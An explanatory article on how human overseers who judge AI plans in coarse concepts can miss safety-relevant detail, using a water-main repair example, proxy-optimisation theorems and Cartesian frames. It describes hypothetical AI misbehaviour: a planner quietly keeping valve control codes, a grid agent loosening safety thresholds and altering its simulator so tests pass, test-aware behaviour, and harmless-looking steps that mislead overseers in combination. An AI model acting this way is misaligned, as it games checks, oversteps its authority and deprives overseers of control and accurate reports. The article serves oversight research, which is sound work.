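# Human evaluation of AI plans through coarse-grained concepts that omit relevant detail

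## What it means to judge a plan in coarser concepts than the planner uses

Many methods for keeping AI systems under human control require a person to approve or reject a system's plan before the system carries it out. The person judges the plan in her own concepts, which may draw fewer distinctions than the concepts the system used to make it. Two plans that differ in safety, or in who ends up in control, can then look identical to her, even if no one is acting in bad faith. This problem comes up in research on scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) and concept alignment (whether people and machines describe the world in the same terms).

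A water main bursts under a small town, and the head of the water department asks an AI system to plan the repair. The system proposes to dig at a certain junction, replace four metres of pipe, reset the electronic controllers on the valves and reopen the line. She thinks about repairs in terms of whether the town has water again, what the job costs and how many days it takes. On those terms the plan looks good, since it restores water in six days for $400,000, and she signs it. Those terms don't cover whether the crew disinfects the pipe before fitting it, or who holds the valve control codes after the crew leaves.

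Both omissions can hurt people. The Government of Ontario's *water main disinfection procedure* requires crews, in every emergency repair, to disinfect all surfaces of pipe and repair parts that will touch drinking water. Under the same procedure, service can count as "restored" before the water is known to be "safe", because normal service is defined by the position of the valves. A crew that suspects contamination must flush the main and take a sample for testing, but in most cases it may reopen the main before the results arrive. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) standard leaves more to judgement, since whether a repaired main needs disinfection depends on the risk of contamination. So suppose that in this town mud has got into the pipe.

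The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), warned in July that attackers were changing the passwords on water utilities' controllers and locking the operators out. Boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation followed. Those attackers were outsiders, but a town that lacks its own codes is in trouble whoever holds them. A utility could plausibly give such work to an AI system. In Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*, a water-industry alliance announces a guide, due in January 2027, to where AI agents have succeeded in the sector and where utilities should avoid them.

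### The terms

The *planner* is the AI system that searches for a plan and proposes it. The *overseer* is the person who approves, rejects or scores the plan, here the head of the water department. A *plan* is a course of action, at any level of detail, that the planner proposes before anyone carries it out.

The overseer and the planner each need a *world model*, which an agent uses to predict the results of actions. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses the term similarly, for a representation, inside or outside the agent, that helps the agent assess likely consequences before it acts. An *ontology* is the set of concepts a world model uses to describe the world. The overseer's world model has concepts for pipes, breaks, crews and budgets. The planner's also has concepts for chlorine levels, soil, controller settings and passwords.

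Her world model correctly predicts that the town will have water in six days, but she lacks a more detailed description of that outcome.

### Coarse-graining and fibres

Write *W* for the set of outcomes as the planner describes them and *V* for the set of outcomes as the overseer describes them. A *coarse-graining* is a map *p* : *W* → *V* that takes each detailed outcome to its coarse description and sends several detailed outcomes to the same one. The map is surjective, which means that every coarse outcome in *V* describes at least one detailed outcome in *W*. The *fibre* over a coarse outcome *v* is the set of all detailed outcomes that share that description:

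*p*⁻¹(*v*) = { *w* in *W* : *p*(*w*) = *v* }

The construction is standard. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an essay on modelling agents by the choices open to them, uses it for "coarse" world models and treats a coarse world as the set of detailed worlds that fit its description.

In the water example, the overseer's terms leave out two facts, each with two possibilities, so there are four detailed outcomes. Disinfecting a few metres of pipe costs too little and takes too little time to show up in her figures.

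| Detailed outcome | Pipe | Who holds the valve codes afterwards | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ | disinfected | the water department | water restored, $400,000, six days |
| *w*₂ | disinfected | only the planner | water restored, $400,000, six days |
| *w*₃ | not disinfected | the water department | water restored, $400,000, six days |
| *w*₄ | not disinfected | only the planner | water restored, $400,000, six days |

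All four lie in one fibre. (A nine-day repair, or one that fails, would lie in another.) Suppose the overseer judges by a rule *g* that assigns "approve" or "reject" to each coarse outcome. To judge a detailed outcome *w*, she translates it into her own terms and then applies her rule, so her verdict is *g*(*p*(*w*)). Since *p*(*w*₁), *p*(*w*₂), *p*(*w*₃) and *p*(*w*₄) all equal *v*, she gives all four outcomes the same verdict, *g*(*v*).

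There are sixteen ways to distribute "approve" and "reject" over four outcomes. A judge who works in *V* can express two of them, approving everything in the fibre or rejecting everything in it. Suppose the overseer would accept only *w*₁ if she knew the details. That judgement is not available to her. If she approves, she lets in three outcomes she would have refused, and if she rejects she loses a perfectly good repair. Scores in place of verdicts do not help, because whatever number she gives to *v* goes to all four. Nor does thinking harder about *g*, which never receives the facts that would tell the outcomes apart. (None of this costs her anything when every outcome in a fibre deserves the same verdict.)

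Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a person's ontology as a function λ that maps a whole course of events ξ to a list of numbers, each giving the degree to which a feature she cares about is present. The worth of ξ to her is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by how much she likes the feature. Two courses of events with the same numbers therefore have the same worth to her. The fibres of λ have the same role as the fibres of *p* above, except that λ records degrees instead of yes or no.

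The map *p* from the planner's descriptions to the overseer's rests on the assumption that the planner's description of an outcome always determines hers. But real ontologies can each draw distinctions that the other lacks. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist, who share the word "motion" but use it to explain different things, so that neither can assess the other's claims in his own terms. An overseer may likewise know things about her town for which the planner has no variable. The problem already arises in the nested case, where the planner's ontology is simply finer than the overseer's, and that case is easier to reason about.

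### Four reasons why a detail fails to reach the verdict

The map *p* combines several steps. The situation leaves some evidence a person could examine, and somebody may condense that evidence into a document. The overseer reads it, forms beliefs in her own concepts about what the plan will do, and bases her verdict on those beliefs. A detail can be lost at any of these steps. Her approval looks the same wherever the loss occurs, but the remedies for each step are very different.

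The overseer may miss a detail because she did not observe it. She may know all about contaminated pipes and still not know whether mud got into this one, which lies two metres down in an unopened trench. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which an AI system learned to control a simulated robot hand from people's judgements of video clips. The hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but sometimes it only hovered between the ball and the camera, and the evaluators rewarded it because they thought it was grasping. They understood what grasping was but needed a second camera angle to see that it wasn't happening. This kind of gap can be handled by making the missing observation or by using a cautious default. Ontario's procedure, for example, puts every break in the category for suspected contamination unless an operator has inspected the open excavation and found otherwise.

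When an overseer lacks a concept needed to judge a plan, a better view doesn't help. Rane and colleagues use a classic finding about young children, who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and then believe that the tall glass holds more. The children see everything an adult would see, but they don't yet have the concept of volume. Likewise, an overseer without the concept of disinfection could stand beside the trench and watch the crew take a pipe off the truck and bolt it in, without noticing that they hadn't disinfected it.

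Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, hold that what a person values, and even what she is capable of valuing, depends on the concepts she is using. Similarly, in Lang and Forré's model, a fact that changes none of the overseer's features cannot change the worth of anything, because they define worth by those features. A fact can still matter to someone who has no concept of it if it affects something she already values. In the water example, the overseer lacks the idea that connects a muddy pipe with illness, but the connection matters to her because she wants nobody to fall ill. Cases where the new concept would change what she wants are harder to resolve.

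*She could work it out but lacks the time or the skill.* The planner might give her the complete work order, hundreds of pages long, in which the absence of any disinfectant from the list of supplies answers the question. She then has all the information and the concept she needs to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of a reader who has every line of a proof of a mathematical conjecture and knows what "correct" means, but still can't tell whether the proof is correct. They distinguish this from partial observation by adding a second function to the model, which gives the features a person *believes* to be present and can differ from λ even when she sees the whole course of events. In this case, more time or a colleague who knows water mains would help her.

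*The summary left it out.* Nobody reads the whole work order, so the overseer gets a one-page summary. If it omits the line about the codes, she never sees a detail she would have understood immediately. Unlike the other reasons, this one involves some person or system choosing what to leave out, and that may well have been the planner. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, warn that an agent's fluent explanation does not verify that its actions were permitted or had the effects it assumed. They also observe that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the low-level details.

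Showing her the full record would fix the omission, but she would again lack the time to read it all. Zhu and Cai add that an operator who sees every tool call an agent makes may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In practice, the reasons overlap. A summary may omit disinfection because the overseer never asks about it, and she may never ask because she has no concept of it.

### Why an overseer cannot simply keep all the detail

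It would be a mistake to conclude that overseers ought to judge plans in the planner's own terms. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, begin from Borges's story of the mapmakers whose perfect map had to be as large as the country, and was of no use to anyone. Their own claim is that people plan with a simplified version of the task and choose the simplification well. They express its value as

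VOR(*c*) = *U*(π*c*) − *C*(*c*)

where *c* is the set of causes and effects that a person bothers to represent, π*c* is the best plan she can make with them, *U* is how well that plan does in the real task, and *C* is the mental cost, which they take to be the number of causes and effects in *c*. Someone rearranging a living room may think about the coffee table and forget the couch. If she then backs into the couch, the omission was a bad one. If the couch stands at the far end of the room, leaving it out was free.

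To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula marks as worth representing, and the result held up in a further experiment that tested memory of the obstacles directly. So people leave out even visible things, and these are mostly things that aren't worth representing.

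Work with AI agents gives a simpler reason to judge plans in coarse concepts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible for people to approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action. At those points, the overseer judges a coarse description of the plan. She could not judge the plan without one, so she has to decide which details it can leave out.

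The maze experiments are only partly reassuring on this point. Participants simplified a task and then planned it themselves, and *U* measures a simplification by the plans its owner makes with it. An overseer instead applies her simplification to someone else's plan. The head of the water department learned to think in terms of water, cost and days over years of repairs by human crews, who routinely disinfected the pipe and had no reason to keep the codes. She could ignore the disinfection and the codes because what the crews did about them hardly ever varied. A planner that does not share the crews' habits can propose a repair that handles them differently.

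## When omitted detail is harmless, and how a planner's search makes it matter

The overseer's coarse judgement is safe as long as any two plans that look alike to her are about equally good. This has to hold for every plan she might be shown, including plans no crew has ever tried.

### The fibre condition

Write *U*(*w*) for the true value of a detailed outcome *w*, meaning the value the overseer would give it if she knew and understood everything that bears on it. Assume for now that each plan leads to exactly one outcome. The overseer has a scoring rule *s* that gives each coarse outcome a number, so a plan with outcome *w* gets the score *s*(*p*(*w*)). Her scores are right for every plan if

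*s*(*p*(*w*)) = *U*(*w*) for every *w* in *W*

Such a rule exists only if *U* is constant on each fibre, since *s* gives every outcome in a fibre the same number. If *U* is constant there, she can use that constant as the score. For approve-or-reject verdicts, outcomes in a fibre may differ in value as long as they all deserve the same verdict.

Hardly anything in practice meets the exact condition. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, make this complaint about planning algorithms: a rule that merges only identical situations is no use where no two situations are exactly alike. So suppose instead that *U* varies by at most ε within any fibre, and that the overseer scores each coarse outcome somewhere between the worst and the best value in its fibre. Her score for a plan is then off by at most ε. Let *w*\* be the best outcome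 on offer and *ŵ* the one with the highest score. Then

*U*(*ŵ*) ≥ *s*(*p*(*ŵ*)) − ε ≥ *s*(*p*(*w*\*)) − ε ≥ *U*(*w*\*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on her scoring error, and the middle step holds because *ŵ* has the highest score. She therefore loses at most 2ε by choosing in coarse terms. If the details she ignores are never worth more than $5,000 to the town, her choice costs the town at most $10,000.

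The overseer loses the full 2ε only if she scores the chosen fibre at the top of its range and the best plan's fibre at the bottom. If she instead scores every fibre by its worst member, she loses at most ε. This caution helps little when ε is large. If almost every fibre contains some outcome in which the town falls ill, she would reject almost every repair.

The bound holds whatever the planner's motives. Even if the planner deliberately picks the worst member of a fibre, it can't make her lose more than 2ε. But ε must hold in every fibre the planner can reach, which is a strong requirement.

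### Plans that unfold over time

Two states of the water system can be equally good today but lead to different futures. For example, two towns may have running water and equal budgets, but one lacks the codes for its valve controllers. Nobody notices a difference until the next burst, when only the town with the codes can close its valves remotely. A model that represents both towns with the single state "main running" predicts the same outcome for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

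To plan over time in coarse terms, the overseer also needs the next coarse state to depend only on the present coarse state and the action. For any two detailed states *w* and *w*′ in the same fibre, any action *a* and any coarse state *v*, this means

P(next coarse state is *v* | *w*, *a*) = P(next coarse state is *v* | *w*′, *a*)

Probability theorists call this property lumpability. Computer scientists call a grouping a bisimulation if it has this property and also respects value. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan call a partition "homogeneous" if its blocks have the property. Their algorithm starts from any partition and splits its blocks only as much as needed to make it homogeneous. An overseer could in principle start from her own concepts and learn which further distinctions she needs.

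In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) examined weaker requirements for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. They distinguished five kinds of abstraction by what each preserves, and restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Planning in the coarse model finds an optimal policy if the abstraction preserves the one-step dynamics, the values of actions under every policy, the values of actions under the best policy, or the best action together with its value. If it preserves only the best action, planning can go wrong. In their small grid world with four variables, an abstraction of this last kind kept only one variable, and planning with it produced a suboptimal policy.

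Knowing the best action in every state isn't enough to judge plans. Suppose the best action with a working water main is to leave it running, whether its pipe is new or second-hand. An abstraction that preserves only the best action can merge those two states. One step earlier, when the main is broken and someone has to choose a pipe, both choices lead to the same coarse state, so a planner using the abstraction picks the cheaper pipe. An overseer can also know the right response to every situation and still misjudge the plans that lead to those situations.

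Small errors also add up. If the coarse dynamics are exact but the value of each step varies by up to ε within a fibre, the bound over *T* steps grows to 2*T*ε, or 100ε for a fifty-step plan.

### What search does to a rare fault

Suppose the town now has to replace several kilometres of main, a job large enough that disinfection is a significant expense. An AI system draws up 1,000 plans that all restore water by the same date. 990 plans include disinfecting the pipes and cost between $2.0m and $2.2m. The other 10 skip disinfection and cost between $1.7m and $1.9m. The overseer still thinks in terms of water, cost and days.

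If the planner proposes one of the 1,000 plans at random, the plan is unsafe 1% of the time. Every unsafe plan costs less than every safe one, so if the planner proposes the cheapest of all 1,000, the plan is always unsafe. If it compares only some of the plans and proposes the cheapest of those, the risk rises with the number it compares.

| Plans compared, drawn at random from the 1,000 | Chance that the cheapest is unsafe |
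|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 500 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The plans are the same in every row, and only the thoroughness of the search changes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar general result. Under its conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from competence. One example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

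In the repair example, every plan under $2.0m among these 1,000 skips disinfection, so an overseer who knew that could refuse any plan that cheap. But this overseer learned to interpret prices from crews who always disinfected, so she scores "$1.8m" higher than any plan with that price deserves. That breaks the assumption that her score lies within the fibre's range. If a few safe plans also cost $1.8m, the fibre would be mixed, and no single score would be right for all the plans in it.

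### Why average accuracy says little about the selected plan

Her rule of thumb, that a plan is safe if it restores water on time, is correct for 99% of the plans, so it would seem reliable to a tester who checked a random sample. But the search for a low price ends at one of the ten plans for which the rule is wrong.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that average accuracy is a weak guarantee. In its simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and people value each one on a scale from 0 to 1 but rate none of them 1. An AI system has passed a test which ensures that its values differ from theirs on at most a fraction β of the states. If β allows even one disagreement, some value function passes the test and still leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst state. This function matches the human values everywhere except at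 the worst state, which it rates 1. In a world of 1,000 states, it agrees with people on 99.9% of them.

Their example is a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0, with the last causing a crash. The system gives the first three settings the same ratings as people do, but rates the crash 1.0. Cross and colleagues extend the result to continuous worlds, where the test allows small differences everywhere and larger ones on a small fraction of states. However strict the test, a catastrophic function can pass, because the region it overrates around the worst state can be small enough to fall within that fraction.

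These theorems prove only that such functions exist. Cross and colleagues call the spike unnatural and expect that most natural functions that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a badly aligned one requires specifying how training selects among the functions that pass. The repair example also gives a reason to expect errors among the highest-rated plans more often than by chance, because safeguards cost money and plans that lack them therefore tend to look good.

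In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same work, Cross points out that a limit on the largest disagreement anywhere would be far more useful than a limit on how often disagreements occur. Cross adds that such a limit is very hard to guarantee, because a change in one small region can break it. The ε in the 2ε bound is a limit of this kind.

Even an overseer whose fibres are perfectly uniform must still know what each fibre is worth. Marklund and colleagues consider a partition of outcomes into cells, with the value constant inside each cell, which is the fibre condition exactly. They assume that the value of one cell tells you nothing about the value of another. For an objective to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent, it must then carry at least

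(1/α) × *D*(τ ‖ *b*)

bits of information about what people want. Here τ is the lowest average value that counts as safe, *b* is roughly what an agent would achieve by optimising an objective unrelated to human values, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The factor α is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it could bring about any one particular cell. When α is small, most cells are out of reach, so the objective needs the right values for a great many alternatives.

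With τ = 0.5, *b* = 0.01 and α = one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits. That is a small computer file, but a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so an overseer would have to give over two million verdicts. The number is this large mainly because of the independence assumption. In fact, anyone who learns that one contaminated main is bad also learns a lot about the others, and Marklund and colleagues call their own treatment of generalisation extreme.

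Both groups also suggest limiting the damage by searching less. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of the options. In the repair example, a quantilizer picks an unsafe plan 2% of the time when it draws from the cheapest half of the plans, 10% of the time when it draws from the cheapest tenth, and always when it draws from the cheapest hundredth. In general, it picks an unsafe plan at most 1/*q* times as often as a random choice from all the options would. The drawback is that the town pays more than it would for the cheapest safe plan. Marklund and colleagues prove that even when an objective carries very little information, some objective and some amount of optimisation together do better than no optimisation. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but an overseer can't use the theorem to work out where to stop.

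### When the planner has a preference within the fibre

So far the planner's objective has depended only on things the overseer can see. If the planner is indifferent among the plans in a fibre, it might pick one at random, and she gets good and bad details in whatever proportion they occur there. A planner with even a slight preference of its own will pick the plan it ranks highest in the fibre every time, because doing so doesn't lower the score she gives it.

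In two of the four outcomes of the small repair, the water department got its valve codes back. An indifferent planner choosing at random would return the codes half the time. A planner that found the codes useful for later jobs would never return them, and her score would be the same as before. That planner would pick a plan that keeps the codes however rare such plans are, even if 999 of the 1,000 plans in the fibre return them.

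When the planner is indifferent, she can learn from how often plans go wrong, at least within a fibre. But once the planner has preferences of its own, she needs to know the worst plan it could find in the fibre.

### Rewards that mention only some of what people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the best-known theorem on omitted detail. They describe the state of the world by *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are finite, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where the cost function *C* is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot receives a proxy utility that rises with *J* of the attributes and ignores the rest, and it moves the world towards the highest proxy utility it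 can reach. The map that drops the ignored attributes is a coarse-graining, and each of its fibres contains all the states with the same values of the *J* attributes.

If the world settles under this process, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could still raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned one, so the world would not yet have settled.

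That need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. The main theorem gives a condition under which it isn't, namely that for every level of utility *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. This condition holds if and only if, for every *u* and every incomplete proxy, optimisation drives utility to *u* or below whenever an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. In terms of fibres, no finite ε exists when unmentioned attributes can fall without limit.

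Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. As a proxy for utility, the designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it shifts resources to the rewarded attributes, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1. Designers who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

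Reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, which accepted the paper, asked how far the results apply to current systems and found the conditions hard to interpret. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, has since argued that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to guarantee that anything gets worse. For example, a world might have two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither below zero, with utility *x* + *y* and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), with utility 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with utility 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), with utility 4. Compactness holds in both cases. Neth also considers the condition too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound, although a proxy can clearly do harm when utility has one.

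Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, optimising the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than they started. An overseer can ask herself whether she is leaving out anything, such as safe water, that is so important that no saving could make up for its loss.

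Naming every attribute doesn't remove the danger either. Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. Among the possible outcomes where no attribute can be raised without lowering another, maximizing some such proxy leads to the one people like least. A restaurant's AI system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still serve as many bad meals as it can. Similarly, a planner whose objective includes disinfection may still sacrifice too much of it for other goals.

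Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related result about effort. They build on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's model an AI system divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. It gives quality *i* the weight

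λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if the evaluator measures it, and (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if not

where *w*ᵢ is the quality's true importance, *r*ᵢ is the reward for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Take two equally important qualities, one of them measured, with *w* = *r* = 1 and λ = 0.5. The weights are then 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, where an even split would be best.

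Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools a system uses, because pairs of tools can interact. If every pair does, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator who can make five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. However, each quality in the model is assumed to depend only on the effort spent on it. A crew that is careful with joints may well be careful with disinfectant too, and when good habits go together like this, the evaluator gets some quality without checking for it.

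### The proposed remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot avoids this kind of harm if it keeps every unmentioned attribute at its initial value. Each coarse outcome then corresponds to at most one reachable state, so the fibre condition holds and any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that making a robot protect a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

They also let the human revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could immediately ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the only safe choice is never to start it. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices unmentioned attributes only as far as the mentioned ones benefit. The human should then name the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ), which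 is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources used. A higher proxy means higher utility as long as the world stays close to its starting point, so she must update the list before the world moves too far. If she names the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot also holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires her to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things start to get worse. That rule assumes that people notice the decline, that they can tell whether the optimisation is causing it, and that the system lets them switch it off. It suits a planner whose work people can watch in progress, but it suits the approval of a finished plan much less well, because the pipe will already have been laid by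 the time anyone in the town falls ill.

### Harmless steps that mislead in combination

Nate Soares, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that an overseer who checks each of a planner's moves for dishonesty can still be misled, because steps that are each harmless may mislead in combination. Developers can train a system to avoid thoughts and actions that look deceptive, but they can't train away general skills such as restating a problem or working around an obstacle without making the system useless. If misleading the overseer would help the system reach its goal, a capable enough system may combine those skills in a way that does so, even though no part of the process involves an intention to deceive.

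Suppose a planner groups small purchases under "materials" to keep the work order short. It moves water testing into a later contract, which brings the completion date forward. It leaves later contracts out of the price because they have their own budgets. Each move has an ordinary justification, and an overseer reviewing them one at a time would have approved all three. Together they make the plan look cheap and quick, because the disinfectant is hidden under "materials" and the testing is left out of both the price and the completion date.

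A list of verdicts on separate steps is itself a coarse description of a plan. All the plans whose steps pass lie in one fibre, and the fibre condition fails if some of them mislead as a whole. Soares's argument doesn't establish how often this will happen. The argument depends on the planner being flexible enough to find such plans and on deception being useful for its goal. It does make it less reassuring when a system avoids crude deception while its abilities are limited, because the system may not avoid subtler deception later.

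### A planner that does not seek approval

Much of this concern seems to apply only to planners that try to please or fool the overseer. A planner that does its task without modeling her or trying to influence her verdict would seem to have no reason to exploit her blind spots.

This is partly right. Such a planner won't tailor a plan to what she overlooks, and its search does no extra harm if hidden faults are unrelated to visible merits. If the ten unsafe plans had been priced like all the others, the cheapest of the 1,000 would be unsafe only 1% of the time. But the planner in that example never considered her approval. It looked for a low price, which favoured unsafe plans because disinfection costs money. Wang and Huang make the same point about their model, which requires only that a system behave *as if* it were maximising the weighted sum, however it works internally.

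This can happen without any thought, as a case from computer science shows. Jose's *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes how Charles Ofria, who was studying simulated evolving organisms in 2000, tried to stop them from replicating faster over time. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually organisms evolved that stopped replicating in the test and resumed afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognise, organisms evolved that sped up at random, so some of them passed. The organisms had no beliefs about Ofria. His test removed only those that replicated fast while he was measuring them.

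Ofria finally solved the problem by applying the rule everywhere. As a commenter on Jose's essay points out, Ofria changed the main environment so that it automatically eliminated any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. After that, there was no unwatched place where fast replication helped an organism. Few overseers can do the same, because they can't directly measure what they care about wherever it happens, as Ofria could. The head of the water department, for example, has no measure of disinfection at all.

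So the danger from a planner indifferent to the omitted details depends on which details tend to accompany the merits evaluators can see. Disinfection, testing and spare parts all take time or money, so a search for cheap, quick plans will tend to drop them. Returning the valve codes takes almost no time or money, so the same search has no tendency to include or drop that step.

The search can also happen outside the planner. If the overseer asks twenty contractors' AI systems for a plan and takes the one with the lowest price, she does the selecting herself, even if each system proposed the first workable plan it found. Developers who train a system on behaviour they only partly observe can select for hidden faults in the same way, before the system proposes any plan to her.

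## Who controls the outcome depends on the level of description

When a planner keeps the valve codes, the town loses a power it used to have, but the overseer's description of the repair stays the same. Describing this loss requires a definition of control that works at both the overseer's level of description and the planner's. Cartesian frames, a formal theory of what agents can choose, offer one.

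### Options, environments and outcomes

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from the table that decision theorists draw for a choice. Each row is an option open to the agent, each column is a state of the environment, and each cell holds the outcome of that row and column together. A Cartesian frame over a set of outcomes *W* is a triple

*C* = (*A*, *E*, ·)

where *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of the environment's, and *a* · *e* is the outcome in *W* that option *a* produces in environment *e*. The environment covers everything the agent does not choose, including what other agents do. A frame contains no probabilities and no preferences. It describes what an agent could bring about and leaves open what the agent will do.

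An event is a set *S* of outcomes, such as all those in which the water department holds the codes. The agent can

- *ensure* *S* if some option leads to an outcome in *S* whatever the environment does;
- *prevent* *S* if some option leads to an outcome outside *S* whatever the environment does;
- *control* *S* if it can both ensure and prevent it.

The requirements for control are strict. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a person who chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing if it will rain. She controls whether she has an umbrella. But if the possible environments also include one in which a meteor hits the Earth before she is born, none of her options guarantees an umbrella, and she controls nothing. She can still ensure that she has an umbrella if no meteor strikes.

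"Observe" has an unusual meaning in this theory. An agent observes *S* if it can follow any policy conditional on *S*. That is, for any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁ the agent also has an option *a* such that, for every *e*,

*a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e* if *a* · *e* is in *S*, and *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e* if it is not

A person who looks out of the window before leaving home has two options that the first person lacked. She can take the umbrella only if it rains, or only if the sun shines. With these, she has an option for every rule of the form "do this in rain and that in sunshine", so she observes whether it rains.

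*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that no agent can both control and observe the same event in a frame with at least one possible environment. Suppose an agent has an option *a*₀ that ensures an event *S* and an option *a*₁ that prevents it. If the agent could also observe *S*, it would have an option that copies *a*₁ when *S* happens and *a*₀ when it doesn't. If that option led to *S*, its outcome would match one of *a*₁'s, which all lie outside *S*. If it led outside *S*, its outcome would match one of *a*₀'s, which all lie inside *S*. So the option cannot exist, which means, loosely, that an agent cannot base a choice on a fact that depends on that choice.

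### What carries over to the coarse description

Take a coarse-graining *p* : *W* → *V*. The coarse frame has the same options and the same environments as the fine one, but each cell now holds *p*(*a* · *e*) in place of *a* · *e*. Some events make sense at both levels. An event *S* in *W* matches an event *T* in *V* if an outcome *w* belongs to *S* exactly when *p*(*w*) belongs to *T*, which means that *S* consists of whole fibres. For matching events, *Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives these results:

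| If the agent can do this at one level | Does it hold from fine to coarse? | Does it hold from coarse to fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure the event | yes | yes |
| Control the event | yes | yes |
| Observe the event | yes | not always |

An agent can ensure an event exactly when all the outcomes in some row belong to it, and the answer is the same at both levels. Observing an event requires more, because the outcome of one option has to equal the outcome of another. Coarse-graining keeps equal outcomes equal and can also make different outcomes equal.

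*Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives the example of an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Working out the answer takes a lot of energy and heats the machine. The AI has six strategies.

| Strategy | The number is prime | The number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Work it out, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Work it out, answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
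| Say "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Waste energy, say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy, say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

Suppose first that the description leaves out the heat, so the rows reduce to four patterns: correct in both columns, wrong in both, correct only for primes, and correct only for non-primes. These are all the possible patterns, so the AI has a strategy for every conditional policy, which means it observes whether the number is prime.

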